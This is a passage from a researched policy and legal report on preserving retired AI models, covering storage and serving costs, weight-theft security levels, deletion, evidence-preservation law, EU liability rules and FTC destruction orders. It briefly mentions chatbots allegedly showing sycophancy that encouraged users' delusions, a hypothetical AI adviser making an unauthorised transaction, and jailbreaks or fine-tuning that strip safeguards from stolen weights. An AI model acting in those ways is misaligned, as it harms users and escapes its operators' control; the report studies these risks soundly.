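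These rates date from summer 2026, and AWS planned to revise them in October. They had already risen by about 20% on 1 July, the second increase of the year, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). Prices also vary between companies, from $4.59 per chip per hour to about $10.60 at the largest cloud companies, according to Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026). At those prices, the examination would cost roughly $2,900 to $6,800. These differences don't change the order of the three steps.

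The cost also depends on the number format. If the developer had served the model at 8 bits per parameter, the weights would fit on one machine and the accelerator costs would halve. But compressing a 16-bit model to save money would make the preserved copy less faithful.

### Storage estimates and serving costs

Supporters of preservation have estimated that storing a multi-terabyte model with its software costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with some redundancy. That is about right, since it falls between the $71 for a slow archive and the price of storage that gives immediate access. Toor, of the storage company Cloudian, lists AWS's standard rate at $0.023 per gigabyte per month, so immediate access would cost $552 a year for one copy of the example model and $1,656 for three. A court can usually wait two days for the files, so the slow archive would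 be enough.

Anthropic's explanation for retiring models is that the "cost and complexity" of keeping them available to the public grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves. This is plausible because, in the example, each model occupies its own accelerators even when nobody is using it. Keeping ten models ready would cost about $8.4 million a year, and a busy service would need several running copies of each. Storage costs also grow in proportion to the number of models, but storing ten would cost only $713 a year.

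Anthropic's statement is therefore a good reason not to keep every old model queryable, but it doesn't justify deleting the weights or refusing to restore a model occasionally. One intermediate option is for a developer to run the example model for one week each quarter and ask researchers and investigators to save their questions for those weeks. The accelerators would cost about $64,000 a year.

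Even constant availability costs little compared with training a leading model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Keeping the example model constantly available for a year would cost about 1% of the GPT-4 figure. But training gives the developer a new product, while a retired model may bring in almost nothing.

### Costs that the prices leave out

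The price lists don't cover the engineers who get the model running. If two engineers needed four weeks, at an assumed $5,000 each per week, their time would cost $40,000, about ten times as much as the accelerators. The work takes longer if the people who built the serving stack have left, because they may be the only ones who remember which of several similar files the company loaded or why somebody added an undocumented correction to the code.

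A regular rehearsal would catch some of these problems while people can still fix them. Running the example model for one day a year would cost about $2,300 in accelerator time. The developer could compare the model's answers with saved ones and write down every step that depended on somebody's memory.

Software also stops working if nobody maintains it. A developer can package a model's software in a container, a bundle that includes most of the other programs it needs. But the container depends on drivers that connect it to the chips, and these change with each generation of hardware. Keeping a model constantly available takes more work, because engineers have to keep the old software compatible with the company's current systems or maintain a separate version of it. An archived model needs this work only when engineers restore it or rehearse restoring it.

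Old chips can remain available for years. AWS still rents out machines with eight Nvidia A100s, a chip that dates from 2020, for $11.80 an hour. Some models run on less common chips, such as Amazon's own Trainium, and moving such a model to Nvidia hardware could mean rewriting part of its software.

Newer chips may be hard to obtain at short notice. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that AWS has sold most of its large blocks of capacity through 2027. AWS holds some back for customers who rent by the hour, but some of these customers report trouble getting even ordinary machines. Customers can reserve accelerators up to eight weeks ahead and for up to six months at a time, according to AWS (2026). A developer that promised to restore a model within thirty days would need a reservation, a supplier's guarantee or spare machines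 of its own.

Preserving more than the final weights raises the storage bill. A hundred training checkpoints of the example model would cost about $7,100 a year in three copies. Checkpoints from which training could resume are several times larger than the weights, because they also include the training algorithm's working values. If 10,000 customers each had a complete 2-terabyte fine-tuned version, three copies of each would cost about $713,000 a year. But developers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Three copies of 10,000 one-gigabyte adapters would cost about $356 a year.

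### RAND's security levels and protection in 2026

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer can't cut off their access by closing an account. In 2024, RAND counted one known leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

After interviewing 32 experts, RAND proposed five security levels. Each level is defined by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

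| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, not on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
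| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks (from a 2026 draft standard) |

The highest security level, SL5, is still a plan. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The level is meant to protect against an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

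Current chips are one obstacle. The draft requires the accelerator to protect itself, but Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the computer's main processor to keep their memory separate from other programs. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that chip makers' commercial security models exclude physical attacks.

It is harder to tell how close developers are to the lower levels. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, as described in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, was meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and broad state hacking campaigns. It was not meant to stop states that targeted Anthropic specifically, or employees who had access to the systems that process the weights or could request that access. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so the two standards are similar but not equivalent.

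Researchers may not always follow these standards. In *Security*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's website, a speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own laptops. RAND's measures prohibit this at SL2 and above.

### Offline copies, isolated machines and live services

RAND assumed that developers have to keep their models online for customers, which limits how far they can isolate the weights. A retired model doesn't have to stay online, so its developer can encrypt the files, disconnect the disks from every network and store the key elsewhere. A thief would then need both the disks and the key. The weaknesses in today's accelerators don't matter because the model isn't running.

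An offline copy is still vulnerable to insiders and accidental loss. If the developer loses the encryption key, it loses the model. To reduce both risks, it could split the key among five people so that any three can unlock the files together but no two can. Keeping more copies makes loss less likely but gives thieves more places to look. RAND advises keeping weights in a small number of closely monitored places.

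An isolated machine for examiners is more exposed, because somebody has to decrypt and load the weights. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers limit this risk with "weight enclaves", which run only approved code and physically restrict how fast data can leave. For example, 15,700 answers of 300 tokens each come to roughly 19 megabytes. At a limit of 10 kilobytes per second, the examiner could export them in about half an hour, while copying the 2-terabyte model would take more than six years.

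Those restrictions could also hinder the investigation. Recordings of a model's internal activity are much larger than its answers, so a strict limit on data would slow white-box work. If the developer approves all the code, it learns what the examiner is looking for and could delay awkward tests. An independent reviewer could check the code instead.

A retired model is most exposed when it is kept running as a live service. Attackers can probe it at any hour, and anyone with an account can try to misuse the model or collect enough answers to train an imitation. Engineers may also give the service less attention as its users move on. Retired software can cause harm even without an attacker, as it did in 2012 when the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated old code. A public service lets researchers work without asking permission, but an examiner with a specific question doesn't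 need the model to be public.

The material preserved alongside a model's weights needs protection too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that a developer's technical know-how is normally spread across code, documents and people's memories. A good preservation package gathers some of it in one place, so a thief could obtain a model and also learn how the developer builds them. Keeping the documentation and the weights in separate archives would reduce this risk.

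### Do old models become harmless?

Attackers have less reason to steal an old model if they can download a better one. RAND similarly argues that securing individual copies of a model has no value once its weights are public. A closed model from 2023 may therefore need less protection today than when it was new.

A retired model keeps its abilities even after newer models surpass it. If it could help a novice make a biological weapon when it was released, the same weights could do so five years later. An attacker can't use a newer model as freely if it is available only through a company's website, because the company can filter requests, watch for suspicious behaviour and close accounts. The risk from a theft falls only when attackers can get similar help elsewhere without such controls, or when defences improve. For example, an old model's skill at attacking a program matters less once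 people have fixed that program's flaws.

Old weights can also become more useful to an attacker as people find better ways to prompt models, connect them to tools and fine-tune them. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic allowed for the possibility that somebody would steal a model in the months after testing and use it to create a more dangerous one. It also thought that attackers could probably remove safeguards easily by fine-tuning.

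A developer should therefore base its protection of a retired model on what the model can do and whether equivalent models are freely available, not just on its age. The developer should also review that decision, since Haggstrom's objection that tests miss dangerous abilities applies to retired models too. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not solve the security problem, although companies want to protect their intellectual property. Their incentive to protect a model probably weakens further once it no longer makes money, even if it is still dangerous.

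### Restoring old weaknesses

A faithfully restored model has all the flaws of the original. If a chatbot encouraged users' delusions, the restored version should do so too, or it would be useless as evidence. The restored version would also be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Developers keep updating their filters as people discover new jailbreaks, so a filter restored to its state in March would be open to those published since then.

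Fixing these faults would change the system under investigation, so the developer or custodian should put new protections around it instead. They can check who is using the system, log every request, disconnect it from the internet and limit what leaves the machine. If they also screen the answers for instructions on making weapons, they should record each answer they withhold, so that nobody mistakes the new screen for part of the original system.

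Restored agents need particular care because they can take actions. In the invented case of the financial adviser, investigators would want to know whether the restored assistant would repeat the unauthorised transaction. They should test it with a simulated payment system and a copy of the old document store, not real accounts. They should also keep the machine off any network, because the old software around the model may have security flaws that nobody will fix.

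### Deletion as a safety measure

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would delete model weights only as a last resort. If a model needed ASL-3 protection that the company couldn't yet provide, it would first look for a temporary measure, such as moving the weights to a purpose-built isolated network. If none was adequate, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights". It expected to need to do this only rarely.

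That policy was still in force when Anthropic promised to preserve its released models. The company made no exception for cases in which the policy called for deletion, so the two commitments could have conflicted if it could not secure a released model.

Anthropic replaced the 2025 policy in February 2026 with what it called a "comprehensive rewrite", based on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps this structure, and its table of contents has no equivalent of the section that contained the deletion clause. In an April update, Anthropic noted that it may still take steps the policy doesn't require, such as pausing development. Deleting a model could be another such step.

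Deleting the weights protects the public only if the developer destroys every copy before anyone steals one. After a theft, deletion could make matters worse, because the thieves would still have the model but the developer could no longer test what it can do or how to defend against it. Deletion also destroys evidence, including evidence that might clear the developer. Courts and regulators sometimes order deletion for other reasons, such as unlawful training data.

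An encrypted offline copy avoids most of these disadvantages, and for the example model it costs less than $100 a year. Deletion is easier to justify if nobody is investigating the model or likely to, and the model is so dangerous that even a small chance of theft is unacceptable. Even then, the developer could let an independent examiner test the model before deleting it, and keep the test results and the model's fingerprint.

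## What can courts and regulators order preserved, opened or destroyed?

US law can require a developer to keep a retired model as evidence if somebody is suing over the model's answers or is likely to. In Europe, new rules will make it risky to withhold evidence about products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. But authorities can also order a company to destroy a model, usually because of how it obtained the training data, and somebody else's lawsuit may depend on that model.

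### The duty to preserve evidence in the United States

A US company has to keep relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Under the usual formula, which the federal court in Manhattan gave in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), the company must suspend its routine deletion and put a "litigation hold" in place. The duty can begin before anyone files a complaint, for example when a lawyer writes to a developer about a user's death. A general awareness that chatbots attract lawsuits is not normally enough.

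The duty covers only evidence relevant to a claim or defence. In the authors' copyright case against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein struck out references to GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and other newer systems, according to Particle News' *Judge Lets Authors’ Download and Output Claims Proceed Against OpenAI*. That left models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, so the authors would now struggle to show they needed GPT-5's weights. The effort must also be proportionate, so judges compare the burden and cost of keeping or producing the evidence with its likely value, the amount at stake and each side's resources.

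Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in the federal courts, sets out what happens when a company loses electronic evidence. It applies only if three things are true:

1. The company should have kept the information because it was facing or expecting a lawsuit.
2. It lost the information because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it.
3. Nobody can restore the information or replace it from another source.

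Suppose a developer deletes the snapshot used to refuse someone a loan, a month after the applicant's lawyer wrote to complain. If Microsoft still has a copy on Azure, the third condition fails and the rule doesn't apply. If no copy survives and the loss damages the applicant's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the damage. The judge might let the jury hear about the deletion, or stop the developer from relying on its own earlier tests of the model.

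Tougher penalties require proof that the developer meant to deprive the applicant of the evidence, and even extreme carelessness is not enough. With that proof, the judge may presume that the lost model would have hurt the developer's case, tell the jury to presume it, or decide the case against the developer.

A company that disobeys a specific court order is in a weaker position, because the text of Rule 37(b) lets judges penalise it without the same proof of intent. Judges still usually reserve the harshest penalties for wilful conduct. Somebody who needs an old model is therefore safer with an order that names the snapshot than with only the general duty to preserve evidence.

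No US court is known to have ruled on whether the duty to preserve evidence covers a model's weights, but the rules give no obvious reason to exclude them. The drafters chose the term "electronically stored information" to cover new kinds of data as they appeared. Rule 34 allows the other side to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" such information, and an expert would want to test an old model.

The closest known dispute is over training data. OpenAI deleted two datasets, Books 1 and Books 2, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that it had given up its right to keep its lawyers' communications about the deletion confidential. OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases.

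### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The best guide to how a court might treat a retired model is another dispute before the same two judges, over ChatGPT conversation logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied Times articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduced them for users. In a January 2024 letter, the Times asked OpenAI to preserve users' requests and the models' output, according to a joint court filing by the Times and other news organisations (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

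A year later the news organisations told the court that OpenAI was still deleting conversations. Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether the company could separate the deleted conversations from the rest or anonymise them. OpenAI replied that users had asked for the deletions and that privacy laws around the world protected such requests. By May it still hadn't told Wang whether it would keep any of this data without an order. Her *Order* (Wang, 2025) of 13 May directed it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user or a privacy law required their deletion.

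OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing useful, and that saving them was disproportionate to the needs of the case. Wang refused in a second *Order* (Wang, 2025) three days later. She said the deleted conversations might differ from the others. For example, a user who had found a way around the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and erase the evidence. She invited both sides to propose limits on the order.

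In October 2025, OpenAI and the plaintiffs agreed to limit which logs OpenAI had to preserve. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save logs that it would have deleted after 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to go on saving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites that the plaintiffs had chosen. In *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Duane Morris, 2025), the law firm Duane Morris advised companies to seek similar limits and to support their requests with evidence of the burden of preservation.

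By then the parties were also disputing access to the logs. The plaintiffs had wanted 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million, with personal details removed. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

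According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Stein accepted that users had a privacy interest but found that the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and a protective order (a court order limiting how the parties use the material) were enough to protect it. He agreed with Wang that conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' work could also be relevant, because they might support OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. He also held that Wang didn't have to choose the least burdensome way of producing the evidence.

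OpenAI had meanwhile delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang said made it unusable. It supplied a more readable version on 22 January. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Later logs would have shown the model and the filter together. Wang postponed a decision on an earlier request for sanctions.

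On 9 July the news organisations filed a much larger sanctions motion. They accused OpenAI of hiding its ability to search its logs and training data, and of continuing to delete conversations after the May 2025 order. They also alleged that more than a million of the 20 million conversations chosen for the sample had disappeared before OpenAI produced it, and that the company had substituted others. They want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to make a finding, binding on the jury, that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying of their work.

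These are the plaintiffs' allegations. OpenAI answered in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). No ruling on the motion appears to have been published by early December 2026. The case has moved on to summary judgment, the stage at which a judge decides which claims need a trial.

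### What this means for someone who wants a model kept

A request to store a retired model should be easier to justify than the request that Wang granted. OpenAI had to stop continual deletions across a service with hundreds of millions of users. A retired model doesn't change, and archiving it costs very little. Its weights also reveal much less about individual users than conversation logs do, although they can contain some personal data.

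Proportionality becomes an obstacle if the plaintiff wants the model ready for queries at all times, which costs far more than storing it. A judge could order storage at once and decide later whether the case justifies the cost of running the model. The storage order should also cover the serving stack, the software needed to run the model. The news organisations complained that OpenAI had deleted some logs and compressed tens of billions of others, which made them unsearchable. An expert given only the weights would have a similar problem, because the model can't be queried without software to run it.

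The plaintiff should make the request early and in detail. Almost 16 months passed between the Times's letter and Wang's first order, and the median model in Siddiqui's census was in service for only slightly longer. A letter asking for "all relevant data" might not make a developer think of its weights, so the plaintiff would do better to list the product, the dates of the conversations, the snapshots in use and the accompanying system prompts and filters.

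The plaintiff must also explain why other evidence is not enough. Wang (2025) denied OpenAI's request for logs of the Times's own use of an internal AI tool because OpenAI had not shown "relevance or proportionality". A developer could similarly object that a family doesn't need the model because it already has the transcript. The family would then have to identify a question that the transcript can't answer.

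The greatest weakness of the duty to preserve evidence is that it depends on somebody expecting a lawsuit before the developer deletes the model. An applicant who never learns that an AI system refused their loan won't send a letter asking for the model to be kept. If the developer has no other reason to expect a claim, it can delete the model without breaching the duty.

### The GPT-4o cases in California

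Lawsuits over GPT-4o may be the first to test these points. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI as JCCP 5431 (*Order Re*, 2026). According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases in the original petition concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes the coordinated cases as arising from GPT-4o in its *Case Update*. In October it announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

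The petition alleges that OpenAI's design of ChatGPT made users psychologically dependent on it, citing human-like mannerisms, "heightened sycophancy", a tendency to prolong conversations and a memory that stored intimate details. It also accuses the company of inadequate safety testing and of failing to warn users. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) summarises one complaint in which the parents of Zane Shamblin, aged 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o.

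The model's behaviour matters because these are largely claims about defective design. California has two tests for a design defect. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. Under the second, if the plaintiff shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury can consider whether a safer design was feasible.

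The old model could provide evidence on both causation and feasibility. An expert could replay the conversation many times with the original settings, then with a more cautious system prompt, and compare how often the dangerous advice appeared. If the cautious prompt made it rare without making ordinary answers worse, the family would have evidence of a safer, inexpensive design. If the advice persisted, or rarely appeared even with the original settings, OpenAI could use the result in its defence. Running the snapshot that preceded GPT-4o would test the allegation that the upgrade led to the dangerous advice.

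Even with such evidence, the families would face disputes that examining a model can't resolve, including over what else was happening in a user's life. It is also uncertain whether a chatbot is legally a product. That question was still open when the parties settled a case against the companion service Character.AI, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

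The petition argues for coordination partly because all the cases involve the "same AI product (and even version)". But several snapshots were named GPT-4o, and the plaintiffs used ChatGPT at different times, so the parties may need to preserve more than one snapshot and establish which ones each plaintiff used.

Murphy's order doesn't mention snapshots or expert testing. It paused the cases and blocked new motions about evidence until a coordination judge took over, but told the parties to keep negotiating over evidence already in dispute. No later public order on either subject is known. The parties may have reached a private agreement, and OpenAI has a duty to preserve relevant evidence even without an order. Federal Rule 37(e) doesn't apply in state court, but California judges can penalise the destruction of evidence under the state's own rules, which also allow parties to test electronic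 information.

### How outsiders inspect a developer's systems

If a court lets an expert test GPT-4o, it will have to decide where and how. Copyright cases offer a starting point, because AI companies have already had to open their training data to opponents. In the New York litigation, OpenAI proposed a "sandbox", which Wang described as a very tightly controlled environment. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts had to travel to a single room in San Francisco and search the data on laptops that OpenAI provided. Courts have long handled secret source code in a similar way, with experts usually reading it on a locked-down computer under limits on copying.

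The news organisations say in their motion that it worked badly. They report nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and say OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. They also say that in November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased all the programs and search results the news organisations had stored on one of the machines. The news organisations then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

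A protocol for testing a model should try to prevent such problems. It could set a deadline for approving software, and require the developer to back up the expert's work every day and not to interrupt a test without telling the court. It should also keep the expert's prompts confidential, because they would reveal the plaintiff's strategy. A neutral technician could run the machine.

Companies may prefer to search the data themselves and hand over the results, as OpenAI proposed with the 20 million conversations. National Law Review observes that this can shift control to the company, since the other side can't check whether the search was complete or try a different approach. The objection would be stronger if the company were questioning a model, because the other side might be unable to tell whether the model's answers were genuine.

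Sampling is a possible compromise when the evidence is a large set of past conversations, though a sample can't replace a counterfactual test. OpenAI (2025) noted in a letter to the court that Anthropic had offered the music publishers suing it five million pairs of prompts and outputs, without filtering them for relevance.

### Europe's new product liability rules

European courts generally give claimants less access to an opponent's files than American ones do. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) narrows that gap. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It counts software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

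The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. A family whose relative was harmed after using a chatbot could therefore try to rely on the Directive. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so the rejected loan applicant could not use it.

Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then be able to order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets and can restrict who sees them. It can also tell the company to present highly technical evidence in a form people can understand.

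If the company fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The company can try to rebut the presumption, and the claimant still has to prove the harm and its connection to the defect. The court can also presume the connection if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. These presumptions don't require proof that the company intended to hide anything, unlike the severe penalties in Rule 37(e).

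It isn't clear how this will work for a retired model. The Directive doesn't mention weights, and no court has yet decided whether "disclosure" includes letting an expert run a model. A developer that has the old snapshot but refuses access risks the presumption, while one that deleted it years earlier could argue that it had nothing "at its disposal" to disclose. The claimant would then have to rely on national rules about destroyed evidence or on the provision for excessive difficulty.

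The time limits also make early deletion risky for the developer. An injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts this period for the modified product. A developer that retires a model after 16 months on the market could face new claims for more than eight years afterwards, and might need the model to rebut a presumption against it.

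These are deadlines for bringing claims, and the Directive doesn't require anyone to keep a model until they expire. But they suggest how long a cautious company would keep one. At the archive prices used earlier, storing three copies of the trillion-parameter model would cost about $710 over ten years and $1,780 over 25.

The rules won't help people harmed by GPT-4o or other models already on the market. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs those products. It has no equivalent presumption and leaves access to evidence to national law.

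### Orders to destroy models

Regulators sometimes want a model destroyed, even though some courts may want one kept. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy models in several settlements after accusing them of misusing personal data.

| Company | The FTC's main allegation | What the company agreed to destroy |
|---|---|---|
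| Everalbum (2021) | Its photo app misled users about facial recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts | The photos, face data used without consent, and models and algorithms developed with users' data |
| WW and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022) | Their weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data, and models and algorithms developed with it |
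| Rite Aid (2023) | Its facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters | Customers' images, and data, models and algorithms derived from them |

Destroying the model stops a company from profiting from data it shouldn't have used. In Everalbum's case, the model wasn't necessarily faulty, so few people would have needed it as evidence. In Rite Aid's case, however, the FTC alleged that the system's errors were more common in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. A customer whom staff had wrongly accused might have wanted to test the system, but the settlement required the company to destroy material that could have helped.

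FTC privacy orders often allow for this conflict with a clause that lets the company keep material it must retain under a law, a court order or the rules on preserving evidence in pending litigation. The wording varies, so a company should check its own order. Such a clause protects only people whose claims have already created a duty to preserve evidence, not customers who don't yet know what happened to them.

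European privacy regulators have similar powers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, regulators can fine the developer, restrict its use of the data, or order it to delete some or all of the dataset. They can also order it to delete the model itself if that is proportionate.

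The Opinion doesn't deal with keeping a model as evidence. Under Article 17 of the underlying law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right to have personal data erased doesn't apply where somebody needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. Article 18 provides an alternative to erasure called restriction, in which a company keeps the data but can use it only for a few purposes, including legal claims.

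These provisions don't allow developers to keep every model forever in case somebody sues. The GDPR also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A developer whose weights contain personal data would have a much stronger case for keeping them if it could point to an actual dispute, or to a fixed retention period based on the deadline for likely claims.

Under US copyright law, a court can also impound infringing copies while a case is under way and order their destruction "or other reasonable disposition" in its final judgment. The Times asked in its original complaint for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contain its work. No US court is known to have ordered the destruction of a large language model for copyright infringement, and Getty has so far failed to persuade the English courts that a model is itself an infringing copy.

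### When two orders conflict

Suppose the Times wins and asks the New York court to order the destruction of GPT-4o while the California families are still waiting for a trial. The Times wants OpenAI to stop benefiting from its articles, and the families want to test how the model behaved. Both could get what they need if OpenAI stopped all commercial use of the model but one copy survived as evidence.

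OpenAI would first have to tell both courts about the conflict, and should not delete anything until they had dealt with it. The New York judge could then postpone the destruction of one copy and require OpenAI to encrypt it or hand it to a neutral custodian. Only the California court's experts could use it, under a protective order. The judge could also choose the event that ends the arrangement, such as the final appeal in the last of the coordinated cases. The custodian would then destroy the copy and certify that it had done so.

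A European regulator could reach a similar result by restricting a model's use instead of ordering its immediate deletion. This would work less well if people could extract sensitive personal data from the weights, because even a sealed copy would carry some risk. The regulator could then shorten the storage period or allow tests only on an isolated machine, with someone checking the model's answers for personal data.

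Future claimants are harder to protect because they have no lawyer to warn the court or regulator about the conflict. An authority could announce a planned deletion some months ahead and invite objections, a chance Rite Aid's customers might have wanted. If nobody objected, the authority could still require independent tests before the deletion.

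## What do AI laws require developers to keep?

The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York require companies to keep documents, and in some cases logs or data, but none mentions keeping a retired model's weights. A law that did require developers to keep every model for a fixed number of years could protect people who discover a harm too late for a litigation hold.

### Documents and logs under the EU AI Act

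The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or assessing people's creditworthiness for bank loans, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. General chatbots usually aren't high-risk.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts its own name on it. Under Article 18, the provider must keep certain documents for ten years after the system goes on the market. Ku and Siddiqui list these as the technical documentation, quality management records, any documents from an outside assessor and the declaration that the system complies with the Act. Under Article 19, the provider must also keep the automatically generated logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

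The technical documentation has to identify the system's version, describe its design and training data, and include dated, signed test reports. Nine years after the launch, an expert could use it to see which tests the provider ran and what error rates the provider reported. But the expert could not run a test the provider had left out, because neither article requires anyone to keep the model in working order.

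Even the logs may not last long enough. In the earlier example, a bank's model refuses a loan in March and the applicant sues in December. If the bank keeps its logs for only the six-month minimum, then in September it could delete the record of the decision. Financial rules may require a bank to keep the record longer, but an employer using a hiring system may have no such duty.

The Act also gives the applicant no direct right to read the documents, which the provider keeps for the authorities. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain them through the national authority that supervises AI products. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask that authority to organise a test of the system. This is the closest the Act comes to providing for a counterfactual test, but it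 is possible only if the system still exists.

### When the EU rules apply

Articles 18 and 19 are not yet in effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems from their original start date of 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed purposes, such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

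Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale, so a provider can keep selling an old design to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that introduced a loan model in 2026 and retired it unchanged in 2029 might never have to keep the model's documents under Article 18.

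The timing of the rules on incidents and inspections is less clear. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not list the chapter containing them among the postponed parts, so that chapter has applied since 2 August 2026. But its rules on reporting incidents cover only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define high risk don't apply until December 2027, so the authorities will probably have little to enforce before then.

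### Could retiring a model break the rule on altering evidence?

When a high-risk system is involved in a serious incident, its provider must normally tell the national authority within 15 days of finding out. The limit is ten days if somebody has died and two days for the most widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model that uses postcodes and systematically refuses loans to people from mainly minority neighbourhoods.

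The provider must then investigate. Under Article 73(6), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 73*, it must inform the authorities before carrying out "any investigation which involves altering the AI system concerned" in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Read literally, this rule doesn't prohibit retirement, because it bans only certain kinds of investigation, and a company that retires a model on schedule isn't investigating anything. The draft guidance is broader. It counts any change that could harm the assessment as an alteration that the provider must report, such as software updates, configuration changes, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools, and modifying log files or decision-making algorithms. It doesn't mention retirement.

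If the broader view prevails, whether retiring a model counts as an alteration should depend on what the company does with it. Ending customers' access while keeping the weights and serving stack probably wouldn't count, because the authority could still test the system. Overwriting the only copy with a newer model would be much like a software update to the part that caused the incident. Deleting the weights would harm a later evaluation even more. It would be strange if a provider had to give notice before overwriting the training data but could delete the model without telling anyone.

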